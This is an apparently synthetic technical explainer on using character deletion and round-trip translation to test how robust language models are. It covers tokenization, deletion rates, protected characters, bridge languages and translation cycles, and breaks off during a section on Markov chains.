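# Character deletion and round-trip translation as robustness tests for language models

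## What the two tests measure and how they differ

Character deletion and round-trip translation test whether a language model still gives the right answer when someone changes the text it receives. In character deletion, a tester removes letters, digits or other characters and closes the gaps. In round-trip translation, a translation system turns the text into another language and then back into the first. Both tests matter because people mistype, copy text badly and word the same request in many ways, while most test questions are carefully edited and worded only one way.

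### Basic terms

A perturbation is a deliberate change to an input to see how the model's output changes. The clean input is the text before any perturbation. *Understanding the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbation* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for perturbing inputs, which are to evaluate how a model behaves and to learn something about the mechanisms behind that behaviour. Robustness means that the model's output stays correct when the input changes in ways that do not affect the right answer.

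A test question might read, "A shop sells 48 pens on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. How many in all?" The shop sells 24 pens on Tuesday, so the answer is 72. A robust model answers 72 to this wording and to any altered version that still means the same. But if the change happens to remove the word "half", the shop sells "as many on Tuesday", and the right answer becomes 96. *FLUKE* (Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues, 2025), a framework for making minimal changes to existing test questions, counts a model as robust if its prediction stays the same or changes together with the right answer. A tester who marks every version against 72 must first remove the versions whose right answer has changed.

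Before a language model receives text, a separate program called the tokenizer usually cuts it into tokens, which can be as short as one character or as long as a whole word, according to OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* In English a token averages about four characters, so the pens question, at 76 characters, comes to roughly 19 tokens. OpenAI also notes that the cuts depend on spelling, capital letters and the surrounding text. A small typing error can therefore have a large effect. In an example from *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025), the tokenizer encodes "young" as one token but the misspelling "youneg" as two, "you" and "neg", neither of which is related to youth. In a similar example from *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenizers, "doctor" is one token but "doctro" becomes "doc" and "tro". Tokenizers that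 favour whole words tended to be more vulnerable to such errors than those that work with smaller pieces.

A model can learn that several token sequences stand for one word, but only from examples. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) illustrates this burden with variants of "strawberry", including misspellings and line breaks, which GPT-4's tokenizer encodes using a total of 22 distinct tokens.

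### One question, altered in two ways

With seven letters deleted, the pens question might read, "A shp sels 48 pns on Monay and haf as many on Tuesdy. How mny in all?" The deletion rate, the share of all characters removed, is about 9%. Most readers will still get 72 by filling in the missing letters, even if they fill some in wrongly, since "pns" could be pens, pins or pans without changing the sum. Deleting a digit, however, can change the answer. If the 8 is deleted, the shop sells 4 pens on Monday, the question looks normal, and the answer is 6. Nobody could recover 72 from that text, because deletion leaves no mark where a character stood.

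Round-trip translation might return "A store sells 48 pens on Monday and half that number on Tuesday. How many are there altogether?" The spelling is correct and the tokens are ordinary. The meaning hasn't changed here, but translation doesn't guarantee that. If the translator had returned "half as many again on Tuesday", the question would describe 72 pens on Tuesday and 120 in all, and a model that answered 120 would have read it correctly.

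*TRIDENT and SHAKTI* (2026), a work on detecting machine-written Hindi, puts the procedure in mathematical form. If S is a text in language L1, L2 is the bridge language (the language the text passes through) and F is the translation function, then the returned text S′ is

S′ = F( F(S; L1 → L2); L2 → L1 ).

*TRIDENT and SHAKTI* treats round-trip translation as a controlled perturbation that approximately preserves meaning while varying vocabulary, syntax and style. However, testers have less control over it than over character deletion, where they know exactly which characters were removed. In a round trip, they choose the translator and the bridge language, then have to read the result to find out what changed.

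### Two uses of round-trip translation

Researchers use round trips for two different purposes, and a score from one cannot stand in for a score from the other.

In the first use, the round trip alters a question before the model answers it. Lin, Liu and Li (2026), in *The Translation Tax Is Not a Scalar*, compared models' accuracy on English multiple-choice questions with their accuracy on the same questions after translation into Chinese and back. They measured the difference between the two accuracies, which any translation errors also affect. Lin and colleagues name three such problems: the translation can distort the meaning; it can produce grammatical but unnatural English, which may itself lower scores; and some material is harder to translate back than to translate out, so errors can be concentrated in particular subjects.

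In the second use of round-trip translation, the model under test does the translating, and the tester measures how much meaning is lost. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), a benchmark of language proficiency, had each model translate 100 English sentences into 29 languages. The same model then translated each result back into English in a separate request, without seeing the original. Three other language models compared the two English versions and scored how much of the meaning survived, on a scale from 1 to 5. In *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026) argue for the same approach because it needs no human reference translations and the judge only has to compare English with English. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) extends the approach to chains of translations in which each output becomes the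 next input.

The slip "half as many again" would spoil a test question in the design of Lin and colleagues, whereas in M-GATE it is the kind of error the test is meant to detect and would lower the model's mark. If a tester combines the two designs by having one model translate a question and then answer the returned version, a wrong answer may come from either the translation or the answering.

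### Other common perturbations

Deletion and round-trip translation belong to a larger family. The table applies six perturbations to the pens question.

| Perturbation | Example | What it preserves | What it changes or risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character deletion | A shp sels 48 pns | Order of the remaining characters | Spelling; information, if the lost character mattered |
| Keyboard typo | A shop sells 48 prns | Word length and all other letters | One letter gives way to a wrong one from a nearby key |
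| Shuffled letters | A sohp slels 48 pnes | Every letter and the length of each word | Letter order |
| Replaced word | A store sells 48 pens | Spelling and sentence structure | Meaning, if the new word is not a true equivalent |
| Paraphrase | On Monday a shop sells 48 pens, and half that number on Tuesday | Spelling and, by intention, meaning | Wording and word order |
| Round-trip translation | A store sells 48 pens on Monday and half that number on Tuesday | Spelling and usually meaning | Wording, in ways the tester does not choose |

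Replacing a word with a supposed synonym can change the meaning of a text. Otmakhova and colleagues give "suspect" changed to "doubt" as one example of a synonym change, but someone who suspects that a story is true and someone who doubts it hold nearly opposite views. Their procedure therefore has people check whether the right answer has changed.

A text's appearance is also a poor guide to how its tokens have changed. Zhuo and colleagues inserted invisible control characters between the visible ones, so that "world" looked the same on screen but reached the model as separate letters with noise between them. In *FLUKE*, Otmakhova and colleagues found that models were more brittle overall, across six tasks, to fluent changes in syntax, style and especially negation than to corruption such as flipped letters. They kept every change small, so the result is weak evidence about text that has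 lost a large part of its letters, but it suggests that correct spelling alone does not make a perturbation mild.

### Where the tests come from

The study of spelling noise in language systems owes much to machine translation. In *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) tested three translation systems that worked with characters or pieces of words on misspelled French, German and Czech. They scored the English output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human reference translation (higher is better). On clean German, a system that built its words from characters scored 34.79. Swapping one pair of neighbouring letters in each word of four letters or more cut the score to 9.25, and replacing one letter per word with an adjacent key cut it to 6.40. With human misspellings, which replaced about 40% of the words in the German test text,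 the system scored 14.02. A German speaker had no trouble translating the paper's scrambled example passage, despite not knowing it beforehand.

Belinkov and Bisk did not include deletion in their artificial noise, but when they checked about 40 natural German errors by hand, 32% were omitted letters, second only to errors that follow the sound of the word (34%). Training on noisy text helped, mainly against the kinds of noise in the training data. The systems they tested were specialised translators much smaller than present language models, which do not show quite the same brittleness. Zhuo and colleagues found that many recent models keep a notable part of their accuracy even when nearly every word is shuffled.

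Round-trip translation is the older test, and began as a check on human translators. A researcher who wants to use a questionnaire in another country often cannot read the translated version. So one bilingual person translates it, a second translates it back without seeing the original, and the researcher compares the back-translation with the original. Brislin (1970), in *Back-Translation for Cross-Cultural Research*, studied the method with 94 bilinguals at the University of Guam. They covered ten languages and translated or back-translated six essays. Subject matter, difficulty and language all affected translation quality. Brislin tried five criteria for equivalence, which either compared meanings or predicted that people would respond alike to both versions. He concluded that a translation's equivalence can be demonstrated by studying people's responses to it.

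Brislin also saw that a perfect match between the original and the returned text can be misleading. Two translators may share a habit of pairing words that are not true equivalents, such as "amigo" and "friend". The second translator may make sense of a poor first translation and repair it. Or the first may keep the grammar of the original, which makes the text easy to translate back but barely usable for people who speak only the other language. Lancaster University's *Back-translation* describes a procedure in which experts examine the result and repeat the process until the meanings converge. A machine round trip does not include this review and repetition unless the tester adds them.

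### Random and adversarial changes

A tester can apply any of these perturbations randomly or adversarially. In a random test, the tester sets a rule, such as "remove one character in ten", and chooses the characters at random. The score estimates the model's average performance under that kind of damage. In an adversarial test, the tester tries many changes and keeps those that produce an error. This search is called a white-box attack if it uses the model's internal parameters and a black-box attack if it works without access to them.

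Random and adversarial scores can differ greatly for the same model. If a model answers 95 out of 100 randomly damaged copies of the pens question correctly, it scores 95% on that question in a random test. It fails the question against an attacker who may try all 100 copies, because a single wrong answer counts as a failure. The random score is relevant to someone who expects careless typing, and the adversarial score to someone who expects deliberate attacks. The literature uses the word "adversarial" loosely. Belinkov and Bisk call their noisy texts adversarial examples, although they applied fixed rules and did not search for the most damaging edits.

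### What each test can and cannot answer

A deletion test with random edits measures how often a model is still right when letters are missing, as happens in hasty typing or a bad scan. It does not predict performance on real misspellings in general, because people also spell by ear and confuse word endings. When accuracy falls, the test does not show whether the model lacks information that the missing letters carried, or has the information but fails on the unfamiliar tokens. Separating these causes requires a perturbation that breaks up the tokens without removing any text, such as the invisible characters used by Zhuo and colleagues.

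When round-trip translation alters a question, it tests whether the model can still solve a problem that nobody worded carefully. It doesn't measure the model's command of the bridge language, which the model never sees if a separate translator is used. The result supports a conclusion about wording only if someone has checked that the correct answer is still the same after translation.

When the model does the translating itself, the score measures how much meaning a text would keep if a user translated it into another language and back with that model. Burkert and colleagues acknowledge that one cannot tell from the score whether meaning was lost on the way out or on the way back, or whether the model misunderstood a sentence or understood it and expressed it badly. They add that two errors can cancel out, so that a bad translation returns as a good English sentence. This is close to Brislin's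 worry about translators who repair each other's work. Burkert and colleagues also note that later research has found a positive correlation between round-trip quality and human ratings of one-way translation. The score can therefore be used to compare models, but a good back-translation does not guarantee that any single translation is reliable for a reader of the other language.

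## Deleting characters: what to remove and how much

A deletion test takes only a few lines of code, but deciding which characters the program may remove and how to count them is harder. These choices matter because one test can remove several times as much text as another with the same reported rate of 30%.

### The procedure

The version below deletes each eligible character independently with probability p. The random draws start from a fixed number, called the seed, so anyone with the same code and seed gets the same damaged texts.

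1. Mark the characters that the program may delete, for example every letter in the question but no digits.
2. Set the seed and give each marked character a random number between 0 and 1.
3. Delete every marked character whose number is below p, and close the gaps.
4. Save the damaged text together with p, the seed and the positions of the deleted characters.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for other values of p, keeping the same random numbers.
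6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 with at least two more seeds.

Because step 5 keeps the random numbers, the copy at p = 0.2 lacks every letter that the copy at p = 0.1 lacks, and usually a few more. The tester can therefore see the rate at which a question becomes too damaged to answer. Lee and Lee (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Korean Jamo-Level Typographical Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, instead started from the clean text and drew new random numbers for each rate. That also works, but a question may lose an important letter at a low rate and keep it at a higher one.

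Anything else in the test that depends on chance needs its own seed. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces into the words of long documents and asked models which lines were missing from a second copy. They used one seed to choose the missing lines and another to place the spaces, so the underlying task was equally hard at every rate of insertion.

The number of seeds matters most when there are few questions. Lee and Lee generated their whole test of 35,030 exam questions with three seeds. Accuracy averaged over all conditions varied by at most 0.07 percentage points between seeds, and the largest spread in any condition was 0.57 points. Such chance differences shrink with the square root of the number of questions. With 500 questions they would be about eight times as large, or nearly 5 points in the worst case.

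If the test removes only one character, the tester can try every position instead of drawing one at random. Shi, Grissom and Trinh (2022) did this in *Rare but Severe Neural Machine Translation Errors Induced by Minimal Deletion*, using older translation models that read text one character at a time. From 351 English sentences they made 14,722 copies, each with one character missing, and found 18 severe errors, about 0.12%. Deleting one random character per sentence would probably have produced one such error or none.

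### Which characters to make eligible

The pens question has 76 characters: 56 letters, 16 spaces, two digits and two punctuation marks. If every character is equally likely to be deleted, about one deletion in five removes a space and joins two words. Choosing characters this way suits a tester who wants to imitate a damaged file or a bad scan, where an error can occur anywhere.

Tests that imitate typing errors are usually more selective. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) and Zhuo and colleagues delete letters only from words of at least three characters, and never delete the first or last letter. *NLPerturbator* (2024), a test for models that write code, follows the same rule and also requires the letter to be lowercase. In the pens question, this leaves 25 eligible letters. The text stays easier to read, and short words such as "on" stay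 whole. But deleting all 25 letters would remove only 33% of the characters, and the test never covers a missing first letter, which can do serious damage. When Shi and colleagues removed the "M" from "Maternal breastfeeding", the model returned a Chinese phrase about raising funds for United Nations peacekeeping.

**Spaces and punctuation.** A missing space damages two words. After "Christian Peace Action Groups" lost a space, a model in the same experiments returned "Christian Peaction Groups" instead of a Chinese translation. *NLPerturbator* and Lee and Lee both test space deletion separately, which is better because its effects can be quite different from those of other deletions. Lee and Lee's Korean results, for example, barely changed when spaces were removed. Most punctuation can be grouped with spaces, but decimal points and minus signs belong with digits because deleting them changes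 the number, as when 2.5 becomes 25.

**Numbers.** Deleting a digit can change the correct answer without anyone noticing. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore protect both digits and number words such as "three" and "hundred". They concede that this makes the errors slightly less realistic, but it keeps altered numbers from distorting the scores. Zhuo and colleagues alter only words made of letters, which protects digits but not number words. For the pens question, a tester should protect "half" as well as 48.

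Names need protection if the answer depends on telling them apart. In a question about Dan and Dean, deleting the "e" from "Dean" makes the two names identical. A single missing character in code can stop a program from running. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) removed words from programming problems but left code and punctuation intact. This keeps the program usable, although an intact function name can reveal the task.

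**Answer options and instructions.** Lee and Lee altered only the question and kept the answer options clean, so that a lower score would reflect trouble understanding the question rather than matching the answer. Damage to the options can also make a question unanswerable. If the choices are 42 and 47, deleting the last digit of each leaves two identical options. Zhao and colleagues left the task instructions clean for a similar reason.

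A tester who wants to know how a system copes with real damaged documents may still allow any character to be deleted, including digits. It then helps to score the questions whose numbers are intact separately from the rest.

### Deletion, masking and keyboard typos

Masking replaces a character with a visible mark, while deletion closes the gap. If "48 pens" loses its second digit, deletion produces "4 pens" and masking produces "4_ pens". A reader of the masked version can see that a digit is missing and can say that the question has no certain answer. The mark also preserves each word's length and the positions of its remaining letters, so "s_op" is more helpful than "sop", which is itself a word.

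*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) tested whether marking the location of deleted lines helps models identify them. Models received a document and a copy with lines missing, and were asked which lines were gone. The score, F1, runs from 0 to 100 and falls when a model overlooks a missing line or names one that is still there. Putting the words "missing line" in each gap raised the average score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 66.9 to 83.3 and that of Llama 4 Maverick from 40.2 to 62.1. Ten underscores in each gap helped less, with scores of 81.3 and 54.5. Fu and colleagues suggest that a model can attend to a mark but not to missing text. The models were given the original and looked for entire lines, so the result is only indirect evidence about single letters deleted from a question.

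Masking is therefore useful alongside deletion. If the tester masks exactly the characters that the deletion test removed, any difference between the two scores comes from the marks. However, a mark can also change how the letters around it are tokenized. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted the letter "A" between other letters, the tokenizer often merged it with its neighbours into a single token. A tester should check how the tokenizer handles a mark before using it.

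The other alternative is to imitate typing errors. The generator by Zhao and colleagues makes four kinds: missing letters, extra letters, wrong letters from a neighbouring key, and swapped letters that are typed with different hands. It chooses a word with probability proportional to the square root of its length, so a nine-letter word is one and a half times as likely to receive the first error as a four-letter word. It also puts errors more often in the middle and at the end of words. People who read 15 English sentences with these errors judged 10 of them natural on average, compared with 4.8 of 15 when the generator didn't use the keyboard layout. In Arabic, the averages were 6.0 with the layout and 6.6 without it, which was not a significant difference.

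Keyboard layout matters little for deletion alone, since a missed key produces a missing letter on any keyboard. The positions of the missing letters can be more or less realistic, but the ratings don't isolate this because they cover all four kinds of error together. Uniform random deletion is better for measuring how much letter loss a model tolerates, because it needs no typing data and its effect on words is easy to calculate. For predicting how a chatbot will serve hurried typists, a keyboard model is more suitable, and real messages are better still.

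### Why published rates are not comparable

The pens question from the previous section, with seven letters missing, has a deletion rate of 9% if the tester counts all characters, or 12.5% if the tester counts only letters. The same text is missing one letter from 41% of its words, or from 64% of the words eligible under Zhuo and colleagues' rule.

If a program deletes one letter from a share w of words that are L letters long, it removes w/L of the letters. For example, deleting one letter from 30% of five-letter words removes 0.3/5, or 6%, of the letters. Published tests differ in more than whether they count words or letters, as the table shows. The table's last column assumes five-letter words where word length matters.

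| Test | What the rate counts | Approximate loss |
|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues, deletion alone | Share of eligible words that lose one letter | 20% of letters in those words at the top setting, 100% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Typing errors per word, of four kinds | 3.5% of letters at the top setting, 0.7, if a quarter of the errors are deletions |
| *NLPerturbator* | A fixed number of letters per prompt | Ten letters are 10% of a 100-letter prompt and 1% of a 1,000-letter prompt |
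| Lee and Lee, final consonants | Share of Korean syllables that lose a letter | 10% of letters at the top setting, 25%, if a syllable averages 2.5 letters |
| Ismailov and Asanova | Share of the remaining tokens to delete at each step | 65% of deletable tokens after ten steps |

Ismailov and Asanova's description of the last row conflicts with their stated rule. They describe prompts that have lost 90% of their text, but removing 10% of the remaining text at each step leaves about 35% after ten steps (0.9^10). A 90% loss would take 22 steps.

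Rounding can also make different rates produce the same number of edits. Lee and Lee round the number of edits down but always make at least one, so a question of ten syllables receives one edit at 5%, 10% and 15%.

### How many words stay whole

With independent deletion, each letter survives with probability 1 − p. A word of L letters stays whole only if all its letters survive, which has the probability

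P(whole) = (1 − p)^L.

| p | 2 characters | 3 characters | 5 characters | 8 characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 90% | 86% | 77% | 66% |
| 0.1 | 81% | 73% | 59% | 43% |
| 0.2 | 64% | 51% | 33% | 17% |
| 0.3 | 49% | 34% | 17% | 6% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 13% | 3% | 0.4% |

Deleting 10% of characters damages about 40% of five-letter words. Longer words are more likely to be damaged, and they often name the subject of a question. The formula also shows why unprotected numbers can largely determine a test score. At p = 0.3, a two-digit number survives in only 49% of copies. If a problem contains three such numbers, all three survive in only 12% of copies, so a model that read everything else perfectly could still score about 12%.

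Two deletion rules can remove the same share of letters and still produce different texts. Deleting exactly one letter from every five-letter word removes 20% of the letters and leaves no word intact. Deleting each letter independently with probability 0.2 removes the same share on average, but 33% of the words stay intact, 41% lose one letter and 26% lose two or more. The second text therefore has more intact words to serve as context, but also more words that are impossible to restore.

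The probability p sets the expected share of eligible characters deleted, but the actual share varies between copies. If the 56 letters of the pens question are eligible, p = 0.1 removes 5.6 letters on average, or 7% of all characters, and most copies lose between three and eight. Tong and colleagues found a negligible difference between the probability they set and the share of characters actually deleted, but their documents were long. For short questions, the tester can avoid this variation by deleting a fixed number of characters, though the survival formula then holds only approximately.

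### How a missing letter changes the tokens

A tokenizer splits text into pieces from a fixed list. If a letter is deleted from a word that has its own piece, the tokenizer has to represent what remains with other pieces, as with the misspelling "doctro" in the previous section. Deleting a letter can therefore increase the number of tokens even though it shortens the text.

Deleting a character sometimes leaves another real word. Shi and colleagues removed the "l" from "health" in "Occupational health and occupational risks", which left "heath", and their model translated the phrase as "occupational ethics". A spell checker would not flag such a word, and the tokenizer may well have an ordinary token for it, so the token count may not reveal the error either. Deleting a space can change the tokens on both sides of it, because the tokenizer now has to divide one long string.

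Testers can measure these changes by running the tokenizer on each text before and after deletion. As a control, they can prepare a text with new tokens but no missing letters. Zhuo and colleagues did this by cutting each word at a random point and tokenizing the two pieces separately, so that "apple" might become "app", "l" and "e".

### Why the unit depends on the script

In English, one character is one letter and usually one keystroke. Korean combines letters, called jamo, into square syllable blocks. The block 감 (gam) contains the consonant ㄱ (g), the vowel ㅏ (a) and the final consonant ㅁ (m), and a typist presses a key for each. Computers normally store the block as a single character, so a deletion program written for English would remove all three letters at once, an error that a single missed key cannot cause.

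Lee and Lee avoid this by taking the block apart, removing the final consonant and putting the rest back together. The result is always a valid syllable. In their example, 감기 ("a cold") becomes 가기, which looks like normal Korean but no longer refers to an illness. Their other four error types are replacing a jamo with one from a nearby key, repeating a jamo, swapping jamo within a syllable, and leaving out spaces. Replacing a jamo often also gives a valid syllable, but repeating or swapping jamo leaves loose letters outside any block.

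To see whether these types occur in practice, Lee and Lee compared them with 729,755 real Korean input errors. The keyboard errors included missing spaces (43.5%), replaced jamo (39.5%), missing final consonants (19.6%), repeated jamo (12.9%) and swapped jamo (3.9%), with some errors counted under more than one type. A test that only drops final consonants would thus cover about a fifth of the keyboard errors.

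A single Chinese character can be a whole word, and Shi and colleagues expected one missing character to harm Chinese sentences more than English ones. With their larger training set, however, translation scores fell by 14% from Chinese and by 20% from English, although one character was about 5% of an average Chinese sentence and under 2% of an English one. The comparison is rough because the two scores come from different output languages, but it does show that equal deletion rates are not equally hard across scripts. A multilingual test should state its unit of deletion for each language and compare each damaged text with clean text in the same language.

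### Which rates to test and what to report

Tests need several deletion rates, because a single score cannot show whether accuracy falls gradually or collapses at some point. Tong and colleagues tested eleven rates of space insertion, from clean text to text with a space between all letters. Gemini 3.0 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were worst at finding missing lines at moderate rates and partly recovered at the highest ones. A test of the two extremes alone would have missed the worst results. With deletion, accuracy cannot recover in this way at the end, because a rate of 100% leaves no text, but it may still hold steady over some rates and drop suddenly at others.

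A reasonable series of deletion rates is 0, 2, 5, 10, 20, 30 and 50%. The steps are closer together at the low end because the share of intact words changes fastest there, and because ordinary typing error rates are more likely to fall in that range. The clean text at 0% should go through the same program and prompt as the damaged versions.

Anyone who publishes a deletion test should report:

- which characters were eligible, and which parts of the prompt stayed clean;
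- the unit of the rate, the value set and the average share of all characters actually removed;
- the share of words and of numbers that stayed whole;
- the seeds, the number of damaged copies per question, and whether higher rates build on lower ones;
- the tokenizer, with token counts before and after deletion;
- whether the model used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, or sampling, which adds random variation of its own;
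- the code and the damaged texts, with a few printed examples at each rate.

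## Translating out and back: translator, languages and rounds

Round-trip translation needs little more code than a deletion test, but nobody can predict how it will change a question. The result depends on the translator, the bridge language, the decoding and the number of rounds. A tester has to fix all four before comparing scores.

### One round, several rounds and chains

The round trip defined earlier, from language A through one bridge language B and back, counts as one round, written R for short:

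R(s) = F( F(s; A → B); B → A ).

A chain of several rounds starts from the clean text s₀ and feeds each returned text into the next round, so s₁ = R(s₀), s₂ = R(s₁) and in general sₙ = R(sₙ₋₁). A round can also pass through two bridge languages before it returns:

R(s) = F( F( F(s; A → B); B → C ); C → A ).

A round with k bridge languages takes k + 1 translations. English to Bulgarian to Russian to English is one round of three translations, and two rounds through Bulgarian alone take four. Papers differ in whether an "iteration" means a single translation or a full round, so their numbers may not be directly comparable.

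*LLM as a Broken Telephone* uses a broader definition. The order of the bridge languages and the model used for each translation can change from round to round, with the models drawn at random. This imitates a text that passes through many translators, but it makes any particular change hard to trace. A test set is easier to interpret if R stays the same throughout.

These formulas assume that the translator receives only the text it has to translate. If the tester asks for the back-translation in the same conversation, the translator can copy the original from earlier in that conversation. Burkert and colleagues avoid this by making a separate request for the back-translation.

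### Making the altered test set

1. Store each question as separate fields: an identification number, the instructions, the question text, the answer options and the correct answer.
2. Mark everything that must come back unchanged.
3. Translate the question text into the bridge language and save the result.
4. In a new request, translate that result back, without supplying the original or the answer.
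5. Compare the marked items in the original and the returned text, and set aside any question in which one is missing or different.
6. Put the returned text together with the clean instructions and the options in their original order.
7. For further rounds, repeat steps 3 to 5 with the returned text as the new input.
8. Check that the correct answer is still correct before any model sees the questions.

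Lin and colleagues could skip the outward translation because OpenAI had already released a Chinese version of MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The researchers drew four questions per subject with a fixed seed and translated these 228 Chinese questions back into English. They then checked whether the identification numbers, the number of options and the position of the correct answer matched across versions. All 228 identification numbers matched. But in two history questions the correct answer was in a different position, and the Chinese and English texts were entirely different questions, an error carried over from the existing translation.

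### What must stay untranslated

As in a deletion test, the tester should leave the task instructions and any program code unchanged, along with option labels and formulas. The tester should also exclude questions about the words themselves, such as "Which word in this sentence is an adverb?" or "What rhymes with 'bread'?", because translation destroys them.

Numbers and names are harder to handle. One method is to swap each for a placeholder, so "48 pens" becomes "N1 pens", and restore it afterwards. However, the translator may need the number to get the grammar right, since the Russian word for "pens" takes a different form after 2 than after 48. Another method is to translate the numbers normally and have a program compare them with the originals. This needs care with large numbers in Chinese, which counts in units of ten thousand, so 250,000 becomes "25 ten-thousands" and can easily come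 back wrong by a factor of ten. Neither method protects "half" in the pens question, because the word is part of the sentence's structure, so someone has to read the result.

Round-trip translation can also erase the difference between answer options. French uses "ombre" for both "shade" and "shadow", so two options that differ only in these words may come back identical. Leaving the options untranslated avoids this, but the question may then come back with a different term from the one in the options. Untranslated options are usually the better choice for testing how models cope with reworded questions.

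### Which system should translate

A tester can translate with a dedicated translation system or a general language model. A dedicated system tends to give the same output for the same input, which makes the test easier to repeat. A language model accepts instructions, such as to leave placeholders unchanged, but it may answer a question instead of translating it. Kopanov and Atanasova (2026), in *Distinguishing Lexical Deviation from Semantic Resilience in LLM-Based Round-Trip Translation*, therefore told their models in every request to output only the translated text.

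A dedicated translation system can change more of the wording than a general language model does. Kopanov and Atanasova put 200 English passages through ten rounds with Google Translate, accessed through an unofficial software library, and with the language model GPT-4o-mini. They used BLEU to measure how much of the wording survived, on a scale where 1 means identical to the original. After one round, the scores ranged from 0.27 to 0.48 for Google Translate and from 0.42 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini, depending on the route and the passages. Language models had written all the passages, so human writing might give different scores.

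When round-trip translation is used to alter questions, the translator should not be the model under test, because a wrong answer could then come from either the translation or the answering. Each model would also receive its own version of the test, and a model that translates well would look more robust than one that translates badly. Lin and colleagues used a DeepSeek model to alter the questions for three OpenAI models. In preliminary trials, the DeepSeek model had scored higher on BLEU than a small version of NLLB-200, an open translation model, and they didn't have enough memory to run a larger version. They acknowledge that an open system would have been better for reproducibility.

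Even with a separate translator, many rounds of translation could make a question easier for the tested model. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Attractor Cycles in Large Language Models*, had several models paraphrase texts repeatedly and measured how predictable each version was to Llama 3 8B. The texts became more predictable with each paraphrase, even though other models had written them. If translation has the same effect, the question's wording would become more like what language models typically produce.

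The exception is a test of the model's own translating, in which the model under test has to do both translations.

### Near and distant bridge languages

Kopanov and Atanasova's results only partly support the expectation that a bridge language similar to English will bring a text back closer to the original than a language with a different grammar and script. The table gives their figures for the 100 passages written by Qwen 2.5, a language model. The meaning score comes from xCOMET, a program trained on human judgements of translations. Higher scores are better, although xCOMET also penalises some harmless rewording.

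| Route from English and back | Google Translate: BLEU, round 1 | BLEU, round 10 | Meaning, round 10 | GPT-4o-mini: BLEU, round 1 | BLEU, round 10 | Meaning, round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 0.480 | 0.453 | 0.331 | 0.703 | 0.653 | 0.640 |
| Russian | 0.368 | 0.340 | 0.290 | 0.668 | 0.623 | 0.646 |
| Chinese | 0.451 | 0.376 | 0.390 | 0.591 | 0.525 | 0.623 |
| Bulgarian, then Russian | 0.323 | 0.299 | 0.235 | 0.670 | 0.611 | 0.627 |
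| Russian, then Chinese | 0.300 | 0.224 | 0.205 | 0.527 | 0.453 | 0.616 |

With GPT-4o-mini, translating through Chinese changed more of the wording than translating through Bulgarian or Russian and lost little meaning, which suits a tester who wants reworded questions. With Google Translate, Chinese preserved the most meaning of the three languages when each was used alone, and Russian the least, so distance from English was a poor guide to how much meaning would be lost. How well the translator handles a particular language also matters. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* tested much longer chains with small open models and found that facts were preserved better through French, German and Dutch than through Thai or Chinese.

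Adding a second bridge language can lower the BLEU score more than adding rounds. With Google Translate, the score was 0.453 after ten rounds through Bulgarian and 0.323 after a single round through Bulgarian and Russian. With GPT-4o-mini, the corresponding scores were similar, at 0.653 and 0.670.

The grammar of the bridge language also determines which details are at risk. Finnish has one pronoun, "hän", for both "he" and "she", so "Anna told Ben that she had won" may return as "Anna told Ben that he had won", which changes the answer to "Who won?" Chinese verbs do not mark tense, so a round trip through Chinese can affect questions about the order of events. A sensible design uses one near and one distant language with the same translator and reports their scores separately. An effect that appears with only one of them is probably due to that language or its translation rather than to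 rewording in general.

### Why more rounds do not always mean more change

Ten rounds of translation are not necessarily a stronger perturbation than one, whereas a higher deletion rate can only remove more of the text. A round can leave a text s unchanged. If the translator always gives the same output for the same input, s is then a fixed point, R(s) = s, and every further round returns the same text.

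A chain can also enter a cycle. In this invented example, a translator with no randomness takes the pens question through French. The first round turns "shop" into "magasin" and then "store", and the second turns "store" into "boutique" and then back into "shop".

| Round | French word used | Returned English |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | A shop sells 48 pens on Monday and half as many on Tuesday. |
| 1 | magasin | A store sells 48 pens on Monday and half that number on Tuesday. |
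| 2 | boutique | A shop sells 48 pens on Monday and half that number on Tuesday. |
| 3 | magasin | A store sells 48 pens on Monday and half that number on Tuesday. |
| 4 | boutique | A shop sells 48 pens on Monday and half that number on Tuesday. |

Round 3 repeats round 1, so round 4 must repeat round 2, and the two sentences alternate from then on. The original never comes back, because "half as many" changed in the first round. The text differs from the original in three words after round 1 and in two after round 50, so here the longer chain gives the smaller change. A tester who looked only at rounds 10, 20 and 30 would see "shop" each time and mistake the cycle for a fixed point.

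Every chain of this kind must end in a fixed point or a cycle if its texts stay below some maximum length. There are only finitely many such texts, so one must eventually recur, though not necessarily early. If the text after round t equals the text after an earlier round j, the chain repeats every t − j rounds from then on.

Wang and colleagues explain that repeats come early in practice because translation is roughly reversible. The previous text is usually a good translation of the current one. With each step in their paraphrasing experiments, the models grew more certain of the next text, and the previous text became easier to reconstruct from the current one. Eventually, two versions were each the most likely rewording of the other.

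### Chains as a Markov process

The argument about repeats fails if the translator chooses its words partly at random, as a language model does under sampling. The temperature setting controls how often unlikely tokens come up. A token's probability is proportional to exp(z / temperature), where z is the model's score for that token. If one token scores a point higher than another, it is about 28 times as likely at temperature 0.3 but only about 4 times as likely at 0.7.

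Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, treat such a chain as a Markov process, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state. Each state is a complete sentence. The probability that one round turns sentence s into sentence s′ is a sum over every sentence u that could occur in the bridge language:

P(s′ | s) = Σ P(u | s) × P(s′ | u).

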